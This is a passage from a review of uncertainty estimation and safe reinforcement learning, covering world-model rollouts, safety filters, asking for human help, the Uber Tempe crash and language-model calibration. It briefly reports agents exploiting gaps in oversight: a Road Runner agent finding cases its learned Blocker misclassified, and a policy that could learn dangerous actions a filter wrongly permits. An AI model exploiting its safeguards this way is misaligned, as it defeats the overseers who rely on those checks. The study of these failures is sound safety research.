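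Low disagreement still does not guarantee an accurate rollout. Error also grew from familiar starting points, where disagreement stayed low. But all the tasks were simulated, and both versions tested belong to one family of models.

### What this means for methods that use disagreement

The consequences depend on how a method uses the uncertainty signal. Plan2Explore may underestimate how much there is to discover beyond the first unfamiliar step, because its imagined rollout can return to familiar states. The agent then visits the unfamiliar place and gets real observations, so the effect is mainly slower exploration.

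Methods that penalise or stop uncertain rollouts are more vulnerable when later steps look familiar after an unfamiliar start. Infoprop, a method by Frauenknecht and colleagues, adds up the information lost at every step of a rollout, which catches many small errors when states are measured directly. In an RSSM, the sum would still include the uncertainty from an unfamiliar start, but it would grow too slowly if every later step looked familiar.

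The safety filter of Seo and colleagues is partly protected because its value keeps the worst margin along the way. If the imagined car jumps out of a forbidden region, the jump itself can exceed the threshold, and the familiar states that follow don't cancel it. Gradual drift is harder to detect. With a threshold of 0.5, thirty steps with a disagreement of 0.1 each would never count as a failure, however far the rollout had moved from reality. New camera images correct the robot's internal state at every step while it is working, but the filter learned its safety values from imagined rollouts. The Jenga result shows that such a filter can prevent many real failures, but not that its long-range forecasts are right.

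Seo and colleagues warn that the model can still mispredict a familiar transition. They add a rule that stops the robot and calls for a person when disagreement exceeds the threshold even for the filter's replacement action. The rule uses disagreement about the next step, where it is most informative.

### Remedies proposed in 2026

Berger and colleagues suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone won't solve the problem and suggest changing how the model represents and infers its internal state, for example along the lines of Becker and Neumann.

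Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, cite this work and change both the estimate and its use. Dreamer's categorical version mixes 1 per cent of uniform probability into every prediction, however much data it has. Their model, LucidWM, replaces the fixed 1 per cent with a doubt that varies:

$$u=\frac{2}{2+S}$$

Here $S$ is the amount of evidence the model computes for the current state and action. Zero evidence gives a doubt of 1, and 38 units give 0.05. Dreamer's fixed 1 per cent corresponds to 198 units for every transition, including those it was never trained on. During training, a penalty pulls the evidence towards zero wherever the data don't support it.

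The model then converts each doubt into a trust of $(1-u)/0.99$ and multiplies the trusts along the rollout. A single step with a doubt of 0.505 halves the trust in everything after it, and later familiar steps can't restore it. Twenty steps with a doubt of 0.05 each reduce the trust to 0.44. When trust is low, the policy learns less from the imagined future and more from the value function's estimate.

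Carrying uncertainty in a recurrent memory addresses the loss of an early warning, but it helps with gradual drift only if the uncertainty rises before the error does. Wen and colleagues prove a bound on the error under the same condition. In their tests, the model raised an alarm before each of 20 falls, while the entropy of its predictions gave no warning of any. In one navigation task, acting on trust cut the number of steps to the goal from 362 to 190. They also tested imagined rollouts with corrupted actions, whereas in Berger and colleagues' rollouts from familiar starts, the error grew under the policy's own actions.

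Other researchers look for signs of error within the world model. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) builds on Dreamer 4 and derives separate warning signals from the parts that encode observations, predict the next state and decode it into images. *MEND* (2026) leaves a trained model unchanged and tries to detect wrong predictions, locate the faulty parts and correct them. It found that much of the error lies in a small share of the internal representation, and that a wrong prediction can look plausible until the true future is known. Its detector reached an area under the ROC curve of up to 0.80.

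## Can an agent explore without causing harm?

An exploring agent such as DEVOTE seeks out unfamiliar states, while the safety filter of Seo and colleagues treats unfamiliar transitions as failures. A robot that learns on real hardware has to reconcile the two, because it can't improve without new data and may fall or crash while collecting them. Vignola, Lee and colleagues point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that nobody can certify a policy as safe without assumptions about the dynamics. Safe exploration therefore starts from something already known, such as a cautious controller or a set of records, and extends it.

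### Limits on expected cost

Researchers usually state the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. Besides a reward, each step has a cost, and the agent solves

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d$$

where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected total reward and cost of an episode under policy $\pi$, and $d$ is the limit.

Suppose the limit is an average of 0.01 collisions per episode. A policy that just meets this limit has ten collisions on average over 1,000 training episodes. A policy that collides every time there is fog can also meet it, if fog occurs in only 1 per cent of episodes. A limit of 0 would rule out both policies, but there may be no policy that satisfies it if random disturbances can be arbitrarily large.

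Many algorithms also meet the limit only at the end of training. PPO-Lagrangian, a common baseline, subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and raises the multiple while the cost is above the limit. If the multiple starts near zero, the agent has to exceed the limit before the penalty becomes strong enough to stop it. For safe exploration, Vignola and colleagues require the policy of every training episode to satisfy $J_c\le d$. This applies the limit throughout training, but a single episode can still exceed it because $J_c$ is an average.

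### Expanding a safe set

A stricter approach, developed through work with Gaussian processes, lets the agent act only where even a pessimistic estimate of the danger is acceptable. Sui and colleagues introduced it in 2015 with SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning a system's settings. Berkenkamp and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in 2017. Their algorithm gradually enlarges the region from which a controller can bring a system back to its target.

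Suppose a walking robot falls if its body tilts by more than 10 degrees, and an engineer wants to know how fast it can walk. Before any test, the Gaussian process predicts a tilt of 6 degrees at every speed, with a standard deviation of 3. The tilts at two speeds that differ by $x$ have a correlation of $e^{-x^2/2\ell^2}$, with a length scale $\ell$ of 0.5 metres per second. The pessimistic bound is the mean plus two standard deviations, or 12 degrees, so the model alone approves no speed. The engineer already knows that 1 metre per second is safe, tests it, and measures a tilt of 4 degrees. The robot then tries 1.5 metres per second and measures 5 degrees. If the measurements are exact, the bounds are:

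| Speed | Bound after the first test | Bound after the second test |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 9.6° | 5.0° |
| 1.9 m/s | 11.5° | 9.5° |
| 2.3 m/s | 11.9° | 11.7° |

The first test makes speeds up to about 1.56 metres per second acceptable, and the second extends this to about 1.95. The robot never has to try a speed whose bound is above 10 degrees.

This is safe only under three assumptions. The engineer must know a safe starting point. The tilt must vary with speed as smoothly as it does in the model. The bounds must contain the true tilt at every speed and after every test. A general guarantee of this usually requires bounds wider than two standard deviations. If the engineer had set the length scale to 1 instead of 0.5, speeds up to 2.1 metres per second would have counted as safe after the first test, and the robot could have fallen on its second test if its legs resonate at 1.8 metres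 per second.

The method can also miss safe options. If the robot falls at speeds between 2 and 2.5 metres per second but walks steadily at higher speeds, the search stops at the edge of that range and never finds the faster gait. Guarantees of good performance therefore cover only the options that an agent can reach through a connected series of safe ones.

### Checking a policy against many models

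The danger of a policy depends on a long sequence of steps, so an agent needs a pessimistic estimate of the total harm. *ActSafe* (2024), by As, Sukhija and colleagues, makes the agent optimistic about the unknown dynamics when it looks for something worth trying, and pessimistic when it estimates the harm. They prove that, under regularity assumptions, the agent stays safe during learning and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time. They also built a version for high-dimensional problems such as control from images.

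The pessimistic half is hard to compute, because the agent must find the model that predicts the highest cost among infinitely many that fit the data. According to Vignola and colleagues, practical methods approximate this search with heuristics and so lose the original guarantee. Their method, SBSRL, instead draws a finite number of models and requires the policy to satisfy the cost limit in each one. It also requires a minimum uncertainty along the policy's path, so that the agent learns something from the episode.

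Suppose the cost limit is 1, the required uncertainty is 2, and a robot car has three options:

| Policy | Reward | Cost in model 1 | Cost in model 2 | Cost in model 3 | Uncertainty along the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the corner | 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 5 |
| Turn wide | 8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3 |
| Known route | 9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |

An agent that averaged the costs would cut the corner, at an average cost of 0.7. SBSRL rejects that policy because of the third model, and rejects the known route because the car would learn too little from it. It therefore turns wide. Once no safe policy has an uncertainty of 2, SBSRL drops that requirement and takes the safe policy with the highest reward. SBSRL has no exploration bonus to balance against the reward.

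The proof starts from models drawn at random from a Gaussian process. With enough draws, at least one is probably within a distance $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere. As data arrive, the method clips every model to the current confidence bounds, which can't move the close one further from the truth. It also lowers the cost limit by

$$\Delta_\zeta=\zeta\sqrt{n}\,\frac{T^2C_{\max}}{\sigma}$$

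to allow for the remaining difference, where $n$ is the number of state variables, $T$ the length of an episode, $C_{\max}$ the largest cost of a step and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. If the policy meets the lowered limit in every model, it meets it in the close one, and therefore meets the original limit in reality. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, where the user chooses $\delta$, this holds for every episode of training.

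This can require an enormous number of models. For example, with four state variables, episodes of 100 steps, a largest cost of 1 and a noise level of 0.1, lowering the limit by no more than 1 requires at least one model to match the true dynamics to within 0.000005. Even if a random draw had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being close enough, the agent would need about 30,000 draws for a 95 per cent chance of getting one. Vignola and colleagues used 30 in their Gaussian-process experiments. Their main experiments also drew each transition separately, which is faster but not covered by the proof.

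SBSRL still kept within the cost limit in every training episode over five runs on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. An agent that checked the cost only in the average model exceeded the limit on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also reached a good policy sooner than two versions of ActSafe that explored for three or five episodes before pursuing reward. In a comparison of ways to draw the models, one variant slightly exceeded the limit on the cart task.

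They then tested a version with a neural-network ensemble on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a stack of tyres. They first trained it on recorded drives to give it a safe starting policy. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so "safe" here means that the expected energy loss is limited, and light bumps are still possible. Over three runs, the car improved on its starting policy while staying within the cost limit, whereas a car that used only the ensemble's average estimate had higher costs. The researchers call the neural version a heuristic and say that the theorems don't apply to it.

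### Learning which actions to block

In many settings, an agent must not fail even once. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) define failure as entering any of a set of forbidden states. An agent also has to avoid states from which it can no longer prevent a failure, as when a robot has stumbled too far to stop itself from falling. They call a state viable if some policy can keep the agent out of the forbidden states for a given time with high probability.

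The Dyna-SAuR algorithm trains a filter policy to recognise which actions keep the agent in viable states. At each step, the filter divides the possible actions with a flat boundary and blocks one side. If the control policy proposes a blocked action, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted one. For a cart that can push with a force between −1 and 1, the filter might permit only forces of at least 0.5. It would then change a proposed force of −0.2 to 0.5 and leave a proposed force of 0.7 unchanged.

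The filter learns entirely in rollouts of a learned dynamics model, where failures do no damage. A rollout fails if it enters a forbidden state or a region where the model is too uncertain, as measured by Infoprop's entropy. Each step without a failure gives a reward of 1, and a failure gives a reward of -100 and ends the rollout. With a discount factor of 0.99, a rollout that fails after 69 steps has a value of about 0, compared with 100 for one that never fails. A small penalty for restrictive boundaries keeps the filter from blocking more than it needs to.

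The training then repeats a cycle:

1. Train an ensemble of dynamics models on all the data so far.
2. Train a new filter in the model until the average time before a failure stops improving.
3. Train a new control policy behind this filter, in the model and in the real environment, for 40,000 real steps.
4. Add the real data to the dataset.

More data makes the model certain over a larger region, so the next filter can permit more. This resembles the growing safe set, although the filter only approximates the boundary.

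Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks, with ten runs each. In one, a cart had to carry an upright pole quickly to a point near the end of its track. In the other, a two-legged walker with 17 state variables had to move forward without falling, leaning too far or jumping too high. They compared Dyna-SAuR with PPO-Lagrangian, with DH-RL, which learns its filter by interacting with a simulator, and with an Infoprop agent that had no safety mechanism.

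On the cart task, Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per run and earned more reward than the other two safe methods. On the walker, it earned as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian. The Infoprop agent earned the most on both tasks but had no protection against failures. The researchers report that Dyna-SAuR had at most a hundredth as many failures as every other method, but they show this in a logarithmic plot of accumulated failures, without giving a table of counts.

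This comparison leaves out the collection of Dyna-SAuR's initial data, which took 30,000 steps on the cart task and 4 million on the walker, without safety constraints. A stabilising controller chose every other action, with added noise, and the rest were random. PPO-Lagrangian and DH-RL received the same number of steps before the count began, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But a real robot that takes 50 steps per second would need 22 hours to collect 4 million, and the failures in those hours would not appear in the result. Records from an existing safe controller could replace this data, but they might contain too few different actions to show which ones are dangerous.

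Frauenknecht and colleagues say that Dyna-SAuR gives no rigorous guarantee. They do prove that a filter's true value in the model sets a lower limit on the average time before a failure. A value of 50, for example, implies an average of at least 138 steps. But some failures could still happen immediately, and the algorithm has only a learned estimate of the true value.

### Planning an escape route

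A predictive safety filter checks each proposed action by planning ahead. It looks for a sequence of actions that breaks no constraint and ends in a region where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If no such sequence starts with the proposed action, the filter replaces it with the closest action that does start one. The system carries out the first action in the sequence and plans again.

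Since the outcome is uncertain, the filter has to check every state that the system could reach. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, show how to compute such reachable sets from an ensemble of neural networks. Their filter, UPSi, surrounds the predicted path with a tube that contains all possible states. With a single state variable, the tube's radius grows as

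$$r_{k+1}=|F|\,r_k+b+e$$

where $F$ is the factor by which the dynamics stretch a deviation, $b$ is the largest possible noise, and $e$ bounds the error from treating curved dynamics as straight.

Suppose a drone's predicted path ends 1.5 metres along a corridor after five steps, and there is a wall at 2 metres. If $F=1.1$, $b=0.1$ and $e=0$, the radius grows from 0 to 0.61 metres. The drone could end up at 2.11 metres, so the filter rejects the plan.

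The tube accounts only for noise, so it is valid only where the networks' average prediction is right. UPSi therefore also requires the whole tube to stay where the networks agree closely. It measures agreement with Infoprop's $K$, the share of the predicted variance that comes from noise, and rejects a plan if $K$ falls below a threshold.

Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the tube contains every reachable state under certain conditions. Within the trusted region, the networks must not underestimate the noise, and their average prediction must be unbiased. The noise must also have a known maximum, and the user must know how sharply the dynamics can curve. They checked the result on a simulated cart and pole for which they knew these constants, and the tube contained the states from 100,000 runs. This guarantee covers every run that satisfies the assumptions, unlike a limit on expected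 cost.

The version tested during learning doesn't have this certificate. It adds up variances instead of worst cases, which in the drone example gives a radius of 0.28 metres instead of 0.61. The drone's furthest predicted position is then 1.78 metres, so the filter accepts the plan. The drone would hit the wall only if five disturbances pushed it in the same direction, most of them near the maximum. This is unlikely with independent noise, but a steady wind could cause it. The tested version checks the networks' agreement only along the centre of the tube. When it finds no acceptable plan, it can break a constraint at a penalty.

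The researchers compared UPSi with an earlier ensemble-based filter, XMPSC, and with MBPO and SAC, which have no filter. They used a pendulum, a cart and pole, and a drone with 12 state variables, with eight runs for each. UPSi earned about as much reward as the others and had substantially fewer failures than XMPSC, especially on the cart and the drone. The researchers suspect that XMPSC does worse there because nothing stops it from exploiting errors in its model, which matters more with many variables. UPSi's optimisation is too slow for many real machines, and the researchers leave hardware tests to future work.

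### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

Each method relies on its uncertainty estimate to show where the model is wrong. Suppose a delivery robot has driven only on dry floors, and every network in its ensemble predicts that it can stop within 1 metre. On a wet floor it needs 2 metres. If the networks receive no information about the floor, their predictions agree as closely as they did on dry floors. SBSRL's neural version classifies the plan as safe in every model, Dyna-SAuR's filter treats the state as certain, and UPSi computes a narrow tube around the wrong stopping point. All three would let the robot drive towards a person standing 1.5 metres away.

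The theorems for SBSRL and UPSi give no protection in this case because their assumptions no longer hold. SBSRL's proof requires a known limit on how far the true dynamics can depart from the prior model, and UPSi's requires unbiased predictions. A small violation may do little harm if the safety margin is larger than the error, but neither theorem establishes how quickly the risk grows with the size of the violation.

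If a robot is tested only on dry floors, a drop in failures does not show that it will be safe on a wet one. Even on dry floors, the tests can miss rare failures. A robot that completes 1,000 independent episodes without failing could still have a true failure rate as high as 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

Overestimating uncertainty mostly lowers performance. A safe set that is too small grows slowly, and the agent may never reach the best policy. Eisele and colleagues saw a possible sign of this on the walker, where performance soon stopped improving. They call the slow growth of the trusted region in high dimensions a limitation. Overestimating uncertainty can also make a filter less safe. If UPSi's estimated uncertainty is too high almost everywhere, it will often find no acceptable plan, and the tested version then falls back on an old plan or breaks a constraint.

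Dyna-SAuR has a further weakness. It trains each filter against the previous control policy and random actions, but the next control policy learns with that filter in place and can reach situations that were rare in the filter's training. If the filter wrongly permits a dangerous action there, and the model predicts a high reward for it, the policy will learn to take it. A penalty for proposing blocked actions does not prevent this, because it applies only when the filter blocks an action.

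In a simulator, researchers can check directly whether an agent relies on its model only where the model is accurate. Eisele and colleagues did this for the first five models from one cart run, applying 32 random actions in each state of two grids of 6,561 states and comparing the predictions with the simulator. Wherever Dyna-SAuR treated the model as reliable, the one-step error was below 0.01, and the model was also accurate well outside that region. The uncertainty estimate was therefore cautious on this task, which helps explain why the cart failed so rarely. Eisele and colleagues report no such check for the walker, whose motion changes abruptly when a foot strikes the ground, so a smooth model is more likely to be wrong there.

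## When should a system slow down, stop or ask for help?

When a safety filter finds no acceptable action, a robot may still be able to stop or hand the decision to a person. Both have a cost, because a stopped robot does no work and a person's time is limited. The basic rule compares this cost with the expected loss from acting. If $p$ is the probability that the action fails, $L$ the loss from a failure and $c$ the cost of help, the system should hand over when

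$$pL>c,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac cL$$

If failure has a loss of 100 and asking for help has a loss of 2, the system should ask for help when the chance of failure is above 2 per cent. This rule needs calibrated probabilities, especially near the threshold. If the model's estimate is 2 per cent but the true chance of failure is 10 per cent, acting without help has an expected loss of 10, not 2.

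The rule also assumes that the person always prevents the failure. If the person fails with probability $h$, the system should hand over when $(p-h)L>c$. With $h$ at 1 per cent, the threshold rises to 3 per cent. Asking for help is worthwhile when the person knows or can do something that the system can't. If the failure depends on chance that nobody can foresee, $h$ equals $p$ and asking doesn't reduce the risk.

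In practice, a detector gives each situation a score, and a designer chooses the score that triggers an alarm. Suppose a robot makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 would end in failure, and a person prevents the failure whenever there is an alarm. With the same costs as before, three thresholds might give these results:

| Threshold | Failures prevented | Needless alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Total cost |
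|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 99 | 38% | 4,318 |
| Medium | 90 | 495 | 15% | 2,170 |
| Low | 99 | 2,970 | 3% | 6,238 |

The medium threshold has the lowest cost, although most of its alarms are unnecessary. If a failure cost 10,000 instead of 100, the low threshold would have the lowest cost.

### Falling back on a safe action

A vehicle can use a simple fallback action when nobody is available to help. Hoel, Wolff and Laine tested this on a simulated truck in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (2020). They trained ten Q-networks with random priors on a one-way highway where other vehicles drove at 15 to 35 metres per second. For each action, the system divides the standard deviation of the ten Q-values by their mean. The truck considers only actions with a ratio below 0.02 and takes the one with the highest mean. If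 there are none, it stays in its lane and brakes at 4 metres per second squared.

In one test, a stopped car blocked the truck's lane and slower traffic blocked the next one. The networks gave the highest average value to keeping the same speed, which would have caused a crash. But the ratio exceeded the limit as soon as the stopped car came within the sensors' range of 200 metres, so the truck braked hard. From 25 metres per second, the truck needs 78 metres to stop when braking hard and 312 metres with its gentlest braking. When an ordinary deep Q-network controlled the truck, it braked too late and hit the car.

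In another test, a car approached from behind in the next lane at 55 metres per second. The ratio was slightly over the limit for changing lanes (above 0.025) and slightly under it for staying in lane and braking gently (about 0.015), so the truck waited until the car had passed. Oncoming traffic was much easier to recognise, with ratios above 0.2.

Hoel and colleagues chose the limit because the ratio settled at around 0.01 in familiar traffic, without considering how bad a crash or an unnecessary stop would be. They switched the rule off in their ordinary test drives, so the results don't show how often the truck would brake hard unnecessarily. The ratio also depends on how the designer sets the rewards. With their discount factor of 0.99, adding 1 to the reward at every step would add about 100 to the value of any action that avoids a crash, so the ratio would fall even if the networks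 disagreed as much as before. The researchers also expect a real vehicle to need a separate safety layer. Their follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (2020), reports that the method can also detect unfamiliar situations at junctions.

### Asking when several options remain

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, use conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a question. Their system, KnowNo, works with a large language model, a network trained on text, which plans the robot's next step:

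1. The language model proposes four possible steps, and the program adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which is right, and its probability for each letter becomes that option's score.
3. The robot keeps every option whose score is above a minimum set with 400 example scenarios.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

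Suppose someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If their scores are 0.55 and 0.35 and the minimum is 0.3, both bowls remain options, so the robot asks which one to use. With a minimum of 0.4, the robot uses the plastic bowl without asking.

For tasks with several steps, each example covers all the steps, and its score is the lowest that the correct option received at any of them. If the correct options scored 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the example scores 0.4, and any minimum score up to 0.4 keeps the correct option available at every step. This gives a guarantee for the whole task without a separate allowance for error at each step.

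The researchers tested KnowNo on a mobile robot in an office kitchen and on an arm that sorted toy food:

| | Kitchen | Sorting food |
|---|---|---|
| Target for correct plans | 85% | 75% |
| Correct plans without asking | 62% | 41% |
| Correct plans with KnowNo | 87% | 76% |
| Tasks completed with KnowNo | 76% | 74% |
| Trials with at least one question | 67% | 92% |

Both robots met their targets for correct plans. The kitchen robot completed fewer tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The guarantee also requires that the language model receive a correct description of the objects and that the person answer faithfully. It doesn't require a good language model. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain letters, the planner still met the kitchen target but needed help in 86 per cent of cases.

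A simpler rule, which added up the model's probabilities until they passed a fixed total, needed help in 81 per cent of kitchen trials to get the same share of plans right. This favours KnowNo, but asking at random is a harder comparison. A robot that asked in a random 67 per cent of trials, always got the right answer, and was right in 62 per cent of the rest would have a correct plan in 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.62 = 87 per cent of all trials. The kitchen result therefore doesn't show that KnowNo picked the right moments to ask. KnowNo did shorten the person's list to 2.2 options on average.

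KnowNo's user sets an average failure rate instead of assigning losses to wrong plans and questions. If a wrong plan has a loss of 100 and a question has a loss of 2, the kitchen robot, which fails 13 per cent of the time and asks 67 per cent of the time, has an average loss of 0.13 × 100 + 0.67 × 2 = 14.3. Asking every time would reduce this to 2, so a target success rate of 85 per cent suits only tasks in which mistakes do little harm.

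### Replacing the person during training

An agent that learns over millions of steps can't ask a person about each one. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent play an Atari game for 4.5 hours and block any action that would lead to a catastrophe. They then trained a network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions and take over from the person. They set its threshold for blocking low, to miss as few dangerous actions as possible, even though this meant blocking some safe ones too.

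In *Pong*, the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and in *Space Invaders* it was the agent shooting its own barriers. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, and the agents still learned to play well. It even stopped a *Pong* agent that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. In *Road Runner*, where deaths happen in more varied ways, the Blocker cut the death rate from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000, but the agent found situations that the Blocker misclassified.

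Agents that received a large penalty for catastrophes but were not blocked from causing them never stopped causing them. In *Pong*, Saunders and colleagues traced this to forgetting. After avoiding the forbidden zone for a while, the agent forgot the danger and had to enter the zone again to relearn it.

This approach needs a lot of human labour when catastrophes are rare. If one happens every 10,000 frames and the Blocker needs 1,000 examples, a person must watch ten million frames. At a tenth of a second per frame, that takes 278 hours. Saunders and colleagues estimate that human oversight would take years for some other Atari games.

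Their Blocker also checks only the current action, which is too late if the agent can't stop quickly. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) therefore checks imagined rollouts. It trains four blocking networks and an ensemble of dynamics models, predicts several steps ahead, and averages the predicted probability of catastrophe over the networks and models. If the average exceeds a threshold at any step, a planner chooses a different action.

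They demonstrated the difference with a simulated puck that had to avoid a forbidden area. With strong brakes, the puck could stop in one step, so checking the present action was enough. With weaker brakes, it needed about 13 steps to stop from full speed, and only the method that looked ahead worked well. That method had almost no catastrophes with either puck. On three robot tasks, it had fewer catastrophes than the other method but didn't eliminate them.

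Averaging can hide disagreement between the blocking networks. If one gives a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe and the other three give 10 per cent, the average is 30 per cent, so a threshold of 50 per cent lets the action through. Oversight took three to five hours per task, partly because Xu and colleagues often started the agent near an obstacle to collect more examples of danger. That is reasonable in a simulator but not on a real machine, where they suggest using records of past accidents instead.

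### Detecting failures in 2025 and 2026

People still do much of this monitoring when robots learn in the real world. *UniIntervene++* (2026) reviews several systems that learn from human interventions. In HG-DAgger, the supervisor decides when to take over, while ThriftyDAgger decides from how novel and how risky the situation is. HIL-SERL stores the person's corrections and uses them in reinforcement learning. The review concludes that with such systems, the operator generally still has to watch the robot, decide when to intervene and supply the correction.

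*UniIntervene++* proposes giving these jobs to a second agent, which also decides when to return control. This agent learns alongside the robot's policy, and a person remains as a final safeguard. The approach could save a lot of labour, but an intervention agent that learns from the same experience as the policy may have the same gaps in its knowledge.

Automatic detectors, such as the one in Seo and colleagues' safety filter, can trigger a call for human help, but their accuracy limits how far they can replace a person. MEND's best area under the ROC curve, for example, is 0.80. If the scores of right and wrong predictions follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that area that catches 90 per cent of the wrong predictions also flags about 54 per cent of the right ones.

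### Passing uncertainty through a driving system

A self-driving car usually has separate components for perception, prediction and planning. *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) argues that each component should pass on its uncertainty as well as its best guess. Otherwise the planner treats mistakes by earlier components as facts.

Their example is an oncoming car that might turn across the vehicle's path. Suppose the perception component gives a 30 per cent chance that the car is in the turning lane. The car will turn with a probability of 90 per cent if it is in that lane and 1 per cent if it is not. If perception passes on only the likelier answer, that the car is not in the turning lane, the planner receives a 1 per cent chance of a turn. With the full probabilities, the chance is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.01, or about 28 per cent. A vehicle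 that slows down when the chance exceeds 2 per cent would therefore do so only if perception passed on the full probabilities.

McAllister and colleagues support this with an illustration rather than an experiment, and acknowledge that it is hard to carry out. A system can pass many samples from one component to the next, but this may be too slow for a moving car. Uncertainty can also grow too large to be useful, because three to ten seconds ahead, other road users could be almost anywhere on the road. A car that only minimised the risk of collision would then never move. The researchers recommend predicting other people's movements together with the car's own actions, since people react to the car.

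### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigated the crash, reconstructed how the car's software had classified her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, outside the car's path |
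| 5.2 | unknown object | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and unknown | alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Every time the classification changed, the Tempe software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Suppose a pedestrian is 5 metres from a car's lane and, a second later, 3.6 metres from it. The two positions give a speed of 1.4 metres per second and an arrival in about 2.6 seconds. The software cannot calculate a speed from the latest position alone. It treated unknown objects as stationary and assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would move along it. It therefore failed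 to predict that the woman would cross.

The car was about 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, and it needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. The classification had changed twice by then, and a rule that slowed the car for objects it could not classify consistently might have prevented the crash.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The software was supposed to use the time to check the hazard while the operator took control, but it gave her no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact. It was also not designed to brake at full force just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about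 a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The crash supports McAllister and colleagues' warning about errors that pass from perception to planning, but it doesn't show that their Bayesian methods would have prevented it. Uber later made a simpler correction: its system now keeps an object's tracking history when the object's classification changes. Uber also now allows maximum braking to reduce the severity of a crash.

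### When stopping or asking fails

Stopping can itself cause an accident. Suppose a truck travelling at 25 metres per second brakes as hard as Hoel and colleagues' fallback does, while a car follows 20 metres behind at the same speed. If the car's driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the car needs a gap of 37.5 metres, so it hits the truck. A system should therefore compare the expected losses of all its options. If the chance of a crash is 3 per cent for continuing, 4 per cent for braking hard and 1 per cent for slowing gently, the vehicle should slow gently.

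Handing control to a person also takes time. KnowNo's robot can wait for an answer, and Saunders and colleagues slowed their games down so that a person could intervene, but a car on a highway can do neither. A car travelling at 30 metres per second with a sensor range of 100 metres reaches a newly detected obstacle in 3.3 seconds. If the driver needs five seconds to look up and understand the situation, the warning comes too late, so the car must be able to handle the emergency itself. Uber's software did alert the operator early before planned handovers, such as when the car was about to leave its mapped area, and slowed the car if the operator did not respond.

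People also pay less attention when they rarely have to act, a risk known as automation complacency. *plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, in Bus and Motorcoach News, quotes the board's finding that Uber did not adequately recognise this risk. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one and rarely checked the recordings of their behaviour. After the crash, it restored the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

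Frequent false alarms may also lead people to ignore real ones. With the low threshold in the earlier example, only 3 per cent of alarms are real. If the person ignores half of all alarms at random, about 50 of the 100 failures still happen. With the medium threshold, only ten happen if the person responds to every alarm.

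## Does training by reinforcement make a language model's confidence better or worse?

KnowNo's robot uses a language model's probabilities to decide whether to ask a question, and those probabilities depend on how the model was trained. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next piece of a large body of text, as the LSTMs did on the Penn Treebank. The training objective is the logarithmic scoring rule, so honest probabilities get the best expected score. Post-training then turns the network into an assistant, now usually with some reinforcement learning. The reward comes either from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer, or from a program that checks whether the answer is correct, and neither kind of reward is a scoring rule.

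Post-training made calibration worse in an early and well-known case, GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the probabilities the model gave to the options in multiple-choice exam questions with how often those options were right. The model was highly calibrated after pre-training and significantly less so after post-training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) helps to locate the cause by comparing three versions of a smaller model, Mistral-7B. The pre-trained version and a version fine-tuned on example answers were both trained with proper scoring rules. They were better calibrated than the third version, which was also trained on preferences between answers using direct preference optimization, a substitute for reinforcement learning that needs no separate reward model.

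### Paying for honest confidence

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else makes guessing worthwhile. A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 on average by guessing and nothing by admitting that it doesn't know. Any confidence it states has no effect on the reward.

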